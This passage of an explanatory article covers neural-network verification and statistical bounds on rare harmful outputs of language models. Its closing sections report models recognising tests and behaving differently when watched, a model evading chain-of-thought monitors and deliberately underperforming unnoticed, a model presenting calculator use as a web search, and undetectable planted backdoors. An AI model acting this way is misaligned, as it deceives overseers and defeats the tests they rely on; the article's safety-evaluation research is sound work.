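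The same method works for any piecewise-linear network. The linear program's variables are the inputs, and its constraints are the limits of the domain and one inequality per hidden unit, which fixes the sign of that unit's sum. The objective is w·(x − x*), where w is the region's gradient. If no input in the domain produces that pattern of signs, the constraints have no solution.

This test rejects almost every network whose centre lies inside the domain, because half of a small ball around the centre fails it. Adding the constraint g ≥ c to each linear program removes this problem when the class region is the set where g is at most c. If the lowest radial product is then at least zero in every region, the score never falls along a ray while it is above c. A ray that leaves the class region therefore can't re-enter it, so the class region is star-shaped. In the example with c = 1.5, the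 constraint raises the lowest product in the region that failed from −1 to 0, which proves that this larger class region is in one piece.

The fully connected digit networks have 300 hidden units and therefore 2^300, or about 10^90, conceivable activation patterns, many of which never occur. But if the first layer's 200 weight vectors are linearly independent, as they almost certainly are, all 2^200 of that layer's patterns occur somewhere in the 784-dimensional space, though perhaps not in the image cube. A computer that solved a million linear programs per second would need more than 10^46 years to solve one for each of these 2^200 patterns.

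### Splitting only where the bounds are too loose

Verifiers avoid this list by proving the property for many regions at once. The usual method is branch and bound, which Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, set out for a quantity that should never be negative:

1. Start with a single box that contains all the inputs in question.
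2. Calculate a lower and an upper bound on the quantity over the box.
3. If the lower bound is at least zero, the property holds throughout the box, so discard it.
4. If the upper bound is negative, every input in the box is a counterexample, so stop.
5. Otherwise, split the box and return to step 2 with each part. When no boxes remain, the proof is complete.

The simplest way to get bounds is interval arithmetic, which carries a range for each unit through the network. Suppose we want to prove that the two-input score g is never negative. Over the whole square, the first four terms are each at least 0 and the last can be as low as −1.5, so the lower bound is −1.5, which is too low to prove the property. We can get tighter bounds by splitting the square at x = 1, where the fifth unit switches on. To the left, that unit is off and the lower bound is 0. To the right, ReLU(x) is at least 1,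 so the lower bound is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Splitting the right part again at x = 1.5 gives lower bounds of 0.25 and 0. None of the three boxes now has a negative lower bound, which proves the property for all six regions.

The first bound was so loose because interval arithmetic ignores that ReLU(x − 1) is large only when ReLU(x) is large too. Linear relaxation, which bounds each ReLU between two straight lines, keeps some of this information. Treating each unit separately limits how tight the bounds can be, while treating all units jointly is slow, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, bound only a selected few jointly. On fully connected digit networks, this let the verifier Marabou solve 49% more problems in 17% less time.

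Branch and bound could also handle the radial condition. To calculate the radial product, one sends x − x* through the network without its biases, keeping each unit in the same state as for x. Each switch multiplies a bounded quantity by a yes-or-no variable, which linear inequalities can express exactly. Checking the condition then becomes one mixed-integer linear program with 300 yes-or-no variables.

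If the program runs out of time, the finished boxes are still useful. In the two-input example, the part of the square with x below 1 has no violations and fills 75% of the square. Proving this part alone shows that a uniform random point violates the condition with probability at most 25%, and further splitting would lower that limit towards the true 9.4%. Boetius and colleagues calculate such limits, which hold with certainty, unlike the zero-failure bound. On networks with five inputs, their method took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier method took 33 minutes.

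### Why some networks defeat every verifier

Verification is NP-hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide, given a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies them all. No known algorithm is fast on every list. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems made by converting such lists into networks with one hidden layer.

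Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause above, the unit ReLU(b − a − c) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second output is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the inputs x. Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the second output is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. A verifier that can decide whether the first output can be 1 while the second is 0 can therefore be used to solve the puzzle.

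The test set contains 100 of these networks, and 50 of them have a solution, which counts as a violation. All the violations lie at corners of the input cube, which have no volume. Uniform random points would therefore give all 100 networks a pass rate of 100%.

Even very simple questions about a network are hard to answer in the worst case. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network with a binary output outputs 0 on every input. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove a similar result for two-layer networks with a single output in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. Trained networks may be much easier to check than the networks constructed in these proofs, so the practical limits have to be found by experiment.

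### What the competition tools attempt

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition. The networks in the 2025 competition had from about 100 to 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. The largest network classifies photographs, but each of its problems covers only small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. Problems that cover an entire domain tend to have few inputs. One group of networks has up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Another group, used to test safety guarantees for control systems at every state within given limits, has between two and six inputs.

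The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, are a good comparison for the digit classifiers because they also have 300 hidden units, though only five inputs. Their original verification took between seconds and days per problem, and some runs never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds. A fully connected digit network has about 177,000 parameters, which is modest by these standards, but a proof that its class region is connected would have to cover a 784-dimensional cube.

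Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a competition with 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN won again, and vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. A new format lets users state properties that compare two runs of the same network, as monotonicity requires, and 50 of the problems concern the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks.

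One competitor, SobolBox, relies on sampling. It evaluates the network at well-spread points, searches near the points that gave the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, meaning they can be false. In the 2025 main track, SobolBox gave 55 of the 62 answers the organisers counted as wrong.

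### Deciding convexity from the weights

Random samples reveal very little about convexity in high dimensions, but the weights can settle it. Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025), in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that a continuous piecewise-linear function is convex if and only if it bends upwards wherever two regions share a boundary. For each boundary, it is enough to take one suitable pair of points x and y on opposite sides and check that

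(∇f(x) − ∇f(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0.

Convexity is easy to check in a network with one hidden layer. Crossing a unit's boundary changes the slope in proportion to that unit's output weight, so the network is convex exactly when no output weight is negative (after merging units that share a boundary). In the two-input example, g has an output weight of −1.5, so it isn't convex.

In deeper networks, a unit can influence the output along several paths. For each unit, one multiplies the weights along every path from it to the output and adds up the products for the paths whose later units are all on. Apart from degenerate cases, the network is convex exactly when this sum is never negative at any input where that unit alone switches. Gagneux and colleagues give an example in which a negative weight does no harm:

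f = ReLU(−u + v − 1) + ReLU(2u + v − 0.5), where u = ReLU(x₁) and v = ReLU(x₂).

When u switches on, the first outer unit is on only if v is above 1. The second outer unit is then on too, so the slope changes by −1 + 2 = 1. The negative weight never takes effect by itself, and f is convex.

They turned this condition into a program and tried it on random networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of two to seven units. The program has to find all the boundaries, and their number grows exponentially with the number of units. A much better method may not exist. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, for ReLU networks with three or more layers, any method for deciding convexity has a worst-case running time of at least the network's size raised to a power proportional to the number of inputs. This result assumes the exponential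 time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of 3-SAT.

### Networks that are convex by design

An input-convex network is convex by design, so it doesn't need the check. Its first layer can have any weights, but all later weights on hidden units must be zero or positive. The sums in the first layer are linear in the input and therefore convex. ReLU is convex and never decreases, so applying it to a convex function gives another convex function. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex. Each later layer repeats these two steps, so the output is convex. Training can enforce the rule by setting any of these later weights that are negative to zero after each update.

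If the score is convex, every class region is convex and therefore connected, both in the whole space and in the image cube. But convex regions can't separate many classes, such as the arms of two interleaved spirals.

### An invertible network followed by a cone

Sapkota and Bhattarai also have a second method for building an invex score, which allows curved regions. An invertible network φ turns each input with n numbers into another list of n numbers, and the score is the distance from the result to a fixed point c:

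h(x) = |φ(x) − c|.

As a function of φ(x), this is a cone with its tip at c. Suppose that φ is continuous, that it reaches every point of the output space exactly once, and that its inverse is continuous too. Then the score has a single minimum and connected sublevel sets:

1. The score is zero only where φ(x) = c, which happens at exactly one input, x* = φ⁻¹(c).
2. From any other input x, draw the straight segment from φ(x) to c and map it back through φ⁻¹. This gives a path from x to x* along which the score falls steadily, so x isn't a local minimum.
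3. If h(x) ≤ r, the whole path stays in the set where h ≤ r. Any two points of that set are therefore connected through x*.

The set has no holes either, because φ⁻¹ produces it by continuously deforming a ball. The proof doesn't depend on how φ was trained, and it needs no test points.

If the matrix of partial derivatives of φ has full rank everywhere, φ still may not be invertible, even with as many outputs as inputs. Sapkota and Bhattarai begin with this weaker condition and say that it does make such a φ invertible. The map from (x, y) to (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) is a counterexample. Its matrix has full rank everywhere, but it sends (0, 0), (0, 2π) and (0, 4π), for example, to the same point, (1, 0). With c = (1, 0), the score is invex, since all its stationary points, in the sense that covers the cone's tip, are global minima, but it has infinitely many separate valleys. The networks they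 propose are invertible by construction, so the error doesn't affect their method.

The proof covers the whole space, but images fill only a cube, and a class region that is connected in the whole space can be disconnected inside the cube. For example, let φ(x, y) = (x/5, y − 2 sin x), which is invertible, and let c be the origin. The class region with threshold 0.8 is a connected, wavy band through the origin. In the box with x between −4 and 4 and y between −1 and 1, however, the points near (0, 0) and those near (π, 0) belong to separate pieces, because the band leaves through the top of the box and comes back between them.

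### Several classes at once

Choosing the lowest of ten separate scores can produce disconnected regions even when each score is perfect. Sapkota and Bhattarai get round this by sending every image through one shared invertible network φ, placing several centres in its output space, and assigning the image to the nearest centre. The points nearest to a given centre form a convex cell, and φ⁻¹ maps each cell to a connected region of the input space. Each region receives a class label. A class may have several regions, but their maximum number is known in advance.

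### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

The table gives test accuracy in percent for their one-network-per-class experiments.

| Type of score | Guarantee | Spirals | Digits, fully connected | Digits, convolutional | Clothing, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 100.0 | 97.09 | 98.08 | 87.76 |
| Input-convex | Convex regions | 82.5 | 96.83 | 94.68 | 81.27 |
| Radial penalty | None | 96.25 | 97.61 | 97.85 | 87.8 |
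| Invertible plus cone | Connected regions | 100.0 | 97.49 | 98.82 | 89.80 |

In the convolutional experiments, the invertible networks were more accurate than the penalty networks, scoring 98.82% against 97.85% on digits and 89.80% against 87.8% on clothing. Sapkota and Bhattarai warn that the architectures differ, so the comparison isn't direct. The gap on digits is 97 of the 10,000 test images, which is too large to be explained by the choice of test images but could easily come from the architecture. With fully connected networks, the penalty networks were more accurate, by only 12 images.

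These results give no sign that connected regions reduce accuracy, though they don't show that invertibility improves it. It is plausible that connectedness does little harm, since thin tubes can join separate pieces of a region. Convexity is much more restrictive, and it reduced accuracy on clothing by 6.5 percentage points.

### Bi-Lipschitz networks

Building in invertibility is usually better than checking for it afterwards. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a single ReLU layer always sends different inputs to different outputs is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a Boolean formula has no solution.

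The invertible residual network, which Sapkota and Bhattarai recommend, consists of blocks of the form x + s(x), where s is a small network with a Lipschitz constant L below 1. A block maps two inputs at distance d to outputs at least (1 − L)d apart, because s can reduce the distance by at most Ld. Different inputs therefore have different outputs. To invert a block, one starts with a guess for x and repeatedly replaces it with y − s(x), where y is the known output. Each step multiplies the error by at most L, so the guesses converge on the correct input.

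A network is bi-Lipschitz if it multiplies every distance by a factor between two positive limits, μ and ν. The guarantee about the minimum is then more informative, because the score h(x) lies between μ and ν times the distance from x to the minimum x*. If μ = 0.5 and the score at some image is 0.3, the minimum is at most 0.6 away from that image.

The lower limit also rules out nearly flat places far from the minimum. Take half the squared score, f = ½h². Wherever φ has derivatives,

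|∇f(x)|² ≥ 2μ² f(x).

This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which limits how small the gradient can be away from the minimum. Invexity requires only that the gradient isn't zero there.

The limits can be too loose to be useful. Ten residual blocks with L = 0.9 guarantee only that μ is at least 0.1^10 (one ten-billionth) and ν is at most 1.9^10 (about 613). With that μ, a score of 0.3 shows only that the minimum lies within three billion units. A design that fixes μ and ν for the whole network gives a much more useful certificate than one that multiplies the limits of separate blocks.

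### An estimate that is always too low

The proof of invertibility needs an upper limit on L. For a ReLU network, the product of the layers' spectral norms is such a limit. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Programs often estimate it by power iteration, which applies the matrix and its transpose repeatedly to a starting vector and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. The matrix can't stretch any vector by more than its true norm, so the estimate can be too low but not too high.

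A 2-by-2 matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 2 has a norm of 3. Starting from (1, 1), the successive estimates of the norm are 2.55, 2.86 and 2.97. If the program stops at 2.55 and rescales the matrix, aiming for a norm of 0.9, the true norm is 1.06. Along the first coordinate, a block could then compute x − 1.06 ReLU(x), which sends both 1 and −0.06 to −0.06. The guarantee fails because the block is not one-to-one.

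More iterations make this less likely, but a certificate needs an estimate that is never too low. The square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries meets that requirement, and here it is 3.61. A tighter estimate that also meets it comes from multiplying the transpose by the matrix, squaring the product, taking the square root of the sum of the result's squared entries, and then taking the fourth root of that number. This gives 3.01. Dividing the matrix by 3.01 is safe, apart from rounding errors.

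### Rounding errors

Most of these proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, but computers round them. Consider the function ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 for x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic it equals x, so it rises as x does. In the usual 32-bit format, representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the computer rounds x away and returns 0 for every input. A proof that the function rises is correct in exact arithmetic, but its conclusion is false for the program that people would run. Trained networks rarely have such extreme weights, but smaller errors can matter when the property holds only by a narrow margin.

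In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of SobolBox answers counted as wrong rose from 55 to 437.

For 2026, the organisers checked every counterexample with fixed software. If a counterexample's output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that produced it still gets full points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule can determine, independently of the software, whether these borderline cases are violations. One tool, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

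Verifiers can also contain bugs. One set of competition problems contains only networks with well-hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof probably means the verifier has a bug. In the longer term, Kaulen and colleagues want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### The property someone wrote down

An invertible network followed by a cone has a single minimum and connected regions even before training, when its answers are no better than guesses. The certificate covers the shape of the regions but not which images lie inside them.

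Properties that sound closer to a system's purpose can also leave gaps. In one competition problem, a network must find objects in an image. The property holds if at least one of its predicted boxes still identifies the object after small changes to the image, however many other boxes are wrong. Another set of problems includes a network that should recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. The researchers who built it collected rephrasings of each question, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around each group. A proof covers every point in a box, including points that correspond to no sentence, but a new way of asking the question may fall outside it.

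## Language models: bounding how often a rare output occurs

Verifiers can only prove a property that someone can write as a formula. "Never helps anyone build a weapon" has no such formula, and a language model accepts almost any text and replies with text of its own. No one can yet certify the behaviour of a large language model, so developers rely mainly on samples.

If 10,000 independent prompts produce no harmful output, the zero-failure bound on the rate is still 0.0003, or up to 300,000 harmful outputs in a billion uses. To show that a billion uses would produce at most one harmful output on average, a developer would need three billion passes with no failures.

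At this scale, another language model, called a grader, usually classifies the outputs as harmful or harmless. A run in which the grader flags nothing bounds only the rate of harmful outputs that it would catch. If it catches half of all harmful outputs, the bound on their total rate doubles to 0.0006.

Language models also differ from image classifiers in that they usually choose each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to probabilities the network computes, so the same prompt can pass one test and fail the next. An overall rate of one in 10,000 could mean that one prompt in 10,000 always produces the harmful output, or that every prompt produces it once in 10,000 tries on average. In either case, 100,000 random uses would almost certainly produce it at least once. But in the first case, an attacker who finds the right prompt can get the output every time.

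### Searching for triggers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate rates too low for plain sampling to measure. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and removed the randomness by always taking the most probable next token. They asked how often a particular token would follow a random prompt. The prompts came from eight distributions, such as English words, Python code and hexadecimal digits, with each token drawn independently.

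To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts from each distribution through each model. As targets, they took up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method had a budget of about 65,536 runs of the model. A clean run of that size gives a zero-failure bound of 0.000046, which is higher than the probability of any target. (For the rarest targets even the "true" values are rough, because a probability of 10^−9 means only about four occurrences in 4.3 billion prompts.)

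Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution that makes the target more common and corrects for the change. Suppose the model outputs the target only when a certain token, with a frequency of one in 1,000, appears at each of three positions. The true probability is 10^−9. If we raise the token's frequency at those positions to one half, an eighth of the prompts produce the target. Each of these prompts is (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 × 10^−9, times as likely under the original distribution, so we weight it by that amount. The average over all sampled prompts, counting the others as zero, is 10^−9, and with 65,536 prompts the typical error is about 1%.

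This works only if the new distribution covers all the triggers. If a second token at the same three positions also produced the target, the true probability would be 2 × 10^−9. The new distribution makes that second token rarer, so the sample would almost certainly miss it, and the estimate would be half the true value with no sign of the error in the sample.

Wu and Hilton used gradients to find a suitable distribution. One version adjusts the token frequencies at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through the space of prompts, replacing one token at a time, and can find tokens that make the rare output more likely only in combination.

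The other two methods extrapolate from activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, instead of looking for triggers. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score of any token, then calculates how often the gap would close. The other splits the final activations for each prompt into two parts, combines every first part with every second part, and counts how many combinations would produce the target. With 65,536 prompts, there are 4.3 billion of these artificial activations. The count is a good estimate only if the two parts are independent.

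The table gives the typical factor by which the estimates were wrong, calculated from the mean squared errors of their logarithms. The constant guess represents plain sampling, which would rarely produce any of the targets.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Bell curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
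| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

An estimate that is off by a factor of five is still useful when the possible values span a factor of 10,000. But these results overstate how accurate the methods would be in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, and before scoring them, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets. An assessor worried about an unknown rare output would not have the true probabilities needed to fit this curve.

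Recombining activations gave better results with more samples, but the improvement levelled off while the results were still worse than those from importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the two parts are not independent enough. They also acknowledge that single tokens are an unrealistic target, since a developer could filter out a forbidden token. The harmful behaviour people worry about usually takes many tokens or a series of actions.

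*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that both approaches fail on the rarest targets. Importance sampling often finds no trigger, in which case its estimate is zero. Extrapolation from activations tends to overestimate the probability, because extreme activations are more common than the method assumes. The paper proposes splitting the rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplying their probabilities, much as the splitting methods do for image classifiers.

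### Triggers that no search can find

Importance sampling needs at least one input that produces the rare output, and finding one can be infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. No known practical method can find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate as about 2^−256 by treating the output as random.

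Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant behaviour that no efficient test of the model's inputs and outputs will find.

Whoever planted the behaviour knows the trigger and can use it at will, so a tiny probability under random prompts doesn't mean the behaviour will be rare.

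### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use a small test to forecast a model's behaviour in a large deployment. Because the model's output is random, a prompt that produces no harmful output in one try still has some probability of producing it, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. Their forecast uses this probability, which gives more information about each prompt than a single pass or failure.

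Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n, −log₁₀ Q(n) is proportional to a fixed negative power of n. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two thirds. The next two values are 2.67 and 1.78, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%. The actual method fits this power law to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

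The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions. Jones and colleagues then measured how likely two Claude models and their base models were to give a particular harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 50 on average (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these errors concern tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time,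 compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Jones and colleagues also sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether some prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Another experiment used ordinary instructions instead of attacks. It gave a model 100,000 job descriptions, such as sales assistant or medical adviser, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no description in the test made the bad answer more likely than the good one, the method forecast how many would do so in a larger set. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler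 method. The paper acknowledges that answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what a model does when it can act freely.

Like the CLEVER score for image classifiers, this method relies on extreme value theory and has the same weakness. Suppose that in the example above, one prompt in 100,000 also contains a phrase that always produces the harmful output. A test of 1,000 prompts would miss the phrase 99% of the time, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would then remain 1.7%. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of those 100,000 prompts contains the phrase and produces the output every time.

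In their experiments, Jones and colleagues forecast for at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested. They expect the method to work for much larger deployments, but a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would cover a million times as many. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, and they leave open what happens when attackers adapt to the model.

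### Estimating from the weights

Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that has since made it a goal to outperform random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that the organisation wants to calculate facts about a network's outputs from its internal structure. Such a method could in principle estimate the rate of a catastrophic behaviour without any examples of it.

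The idea is easy to see for one ReLU unit. If its inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve, their weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation σ that we can calculate from the weights. The unit's average output is then exactly σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ. Estimating it from 10,000 random inputs instead would typically give an error of 1.5%. The second layer is harder because its inputs, the first layer's outputs, don't follow a bell curve and aren't independent.

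In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC extends this to fully connected networks with several layers and random weights. Its method estimates the average output without running the network, and for wide networks it is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice. ARC describes the result as part of the base case of an induction that does not yet cover trained networks. Extending it to them may be much harder, since training gives the weights structure that random weights lack.

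To handle trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a formal description of that structure. According to *Competing with sampling*, the description could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm would read it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists what is still needed, including tools for identifying structure as training adds it.

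ARC also runs a public contest with the company AIcrowd. Entrants receive a network's weights and must predict the average value of its units over random inputs. According to AIcrowd's *Problem setup*, the score is the mean squared error in the last layer, and entrants can lower their score up to tenfold by using less computation.

An estimator could beat sampling on this measure without giving any information about how likely a rare output is. If an output has probability 10^−9, an estimate from 65,536 samples has a typical error of about 1.2 × 10^−7, more than 100 times the true value. A program that always answers zero has an error of only 10^−9, so it beats sampling. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by scoring the ratio of the estimate to the true probability. An estimator for catastrophic behaviour would need to do well on a measure like theirs.

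### When a representative rate is the right quantity

Many decisions don't depend on events this rare. A developer deciding whether to replace one model with another may want to know whether the new one will lie to users more often, and can find out by comparing how often each model lies in ordinary use. An adversarial search doesn't measure that frequency. As Jones and colleagues point out, it can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and it can also miss common ones if it searches the wrong inputs.

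Difficult test sets have a similar limitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its challenging prompts don't represent average use, because the company built the set around cases that earlier models handled badly.

OpenAI therefore also samples from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent conversations with an existing model, remove the model's last reply from each, and have the new model write a replacement. A grader then counts how often the new replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

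OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases where a comparison was possible, the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

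For the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers had registered the hypothesis that simulation would be more accurate than assuming no change. The results didn't support it. Simulation was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. Nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, which favours a forecast of no change. Simulation was better for eight of the other 11.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. More samples would not have corrected this error, which arose mostly because the simulated tools and surroundings differed slightly from the real ones.

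OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A rate just below that limit would still mean nearly 5,000 cases in a billion messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a run of a million has only about a 10% chance of including an example.

### When use changes

The images that a digit classifier will receive are fairly predictable, but nobody knows in advance what people will ask a new language model. If no prompt becomes more than k times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of k. With 10,000 test prompts, no failures and k = 10, the bound rises from 0.0003 to 0.003. No such k exists for a kind of prompt that was absent from the test distribution. Publishing a newly discovered attack can make a prompt common overnight, even though the model hasn't changed.

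The change in conversations had a modest effect among ordinary ChatGPT users. Williams and colleagues estimate that, with a perfect imitation of the real environment, it would still have caused errors of up to a factor of about 2.5 for GPT-5.4. But they compared successive versions of the same product and excluded business customers, programs that call the model directly, and conversations with attached files. A product with new abilities could attract very different requests.

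Outside assessors usually can't see real conversations, so OpenAI tested the public collection WildChat as a substitute. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. An outside assessor could therefore usefully estimate how often common misbehaviour occurs, but not rare failures.

### Models that recognise a test

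Unlike a digit classifier, a language model may be able to respond differently because it is being tested, since prompts written for a test often look artificial. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*).

Suppose a model misbehaves only on prompts it classifies as coming from a real user. If it classifies 99% of 10,000 test prompts as tests, only the other 100 can reveal the misbehaviour. A clean run then bounds the rate of misbehaviour on prompts the model classifies as real at 3%, instead of 0.03%. If the model classifies every test prompt as a test, a clean run gives no bound for real use, however many prompts the test contains.

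Real conversations contain far fewer clues that a model is being tested than traditional test sets do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of the examples in traditional test sets. This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 found few signs that the simulated conversations were tests, though a more capable model might notice differences that it missed.

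For coding agents, which can call tools hundreds of times in one task, OpenAI used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, the simulated sessions were mistaken for real ones in only 11.6% of comparisons. After the simulating model received the original session, the code and records of earlier tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected if the two were indistinguishable.

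According to the summary of OpenAI's November 2026 system card in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Mowshowitz argues that developers should assume future models in this series will always recognise a test unless OpenAI changes course. The reported result doesn't establish that they will, but it makes an artificial test that finds no failures harder to interpret.

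Counting how often a model mentions a test gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises one. OpenAI calls reasoning about grading or oversight "metagaming" and notes that it may stop appearing in the chain of thought as training continues. OpenAI reports in its GPT-6 Astra card that when researchers instructed the model to underperform deliberately, it could do so without its monitors noticing. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the same model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI later cautioned that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.
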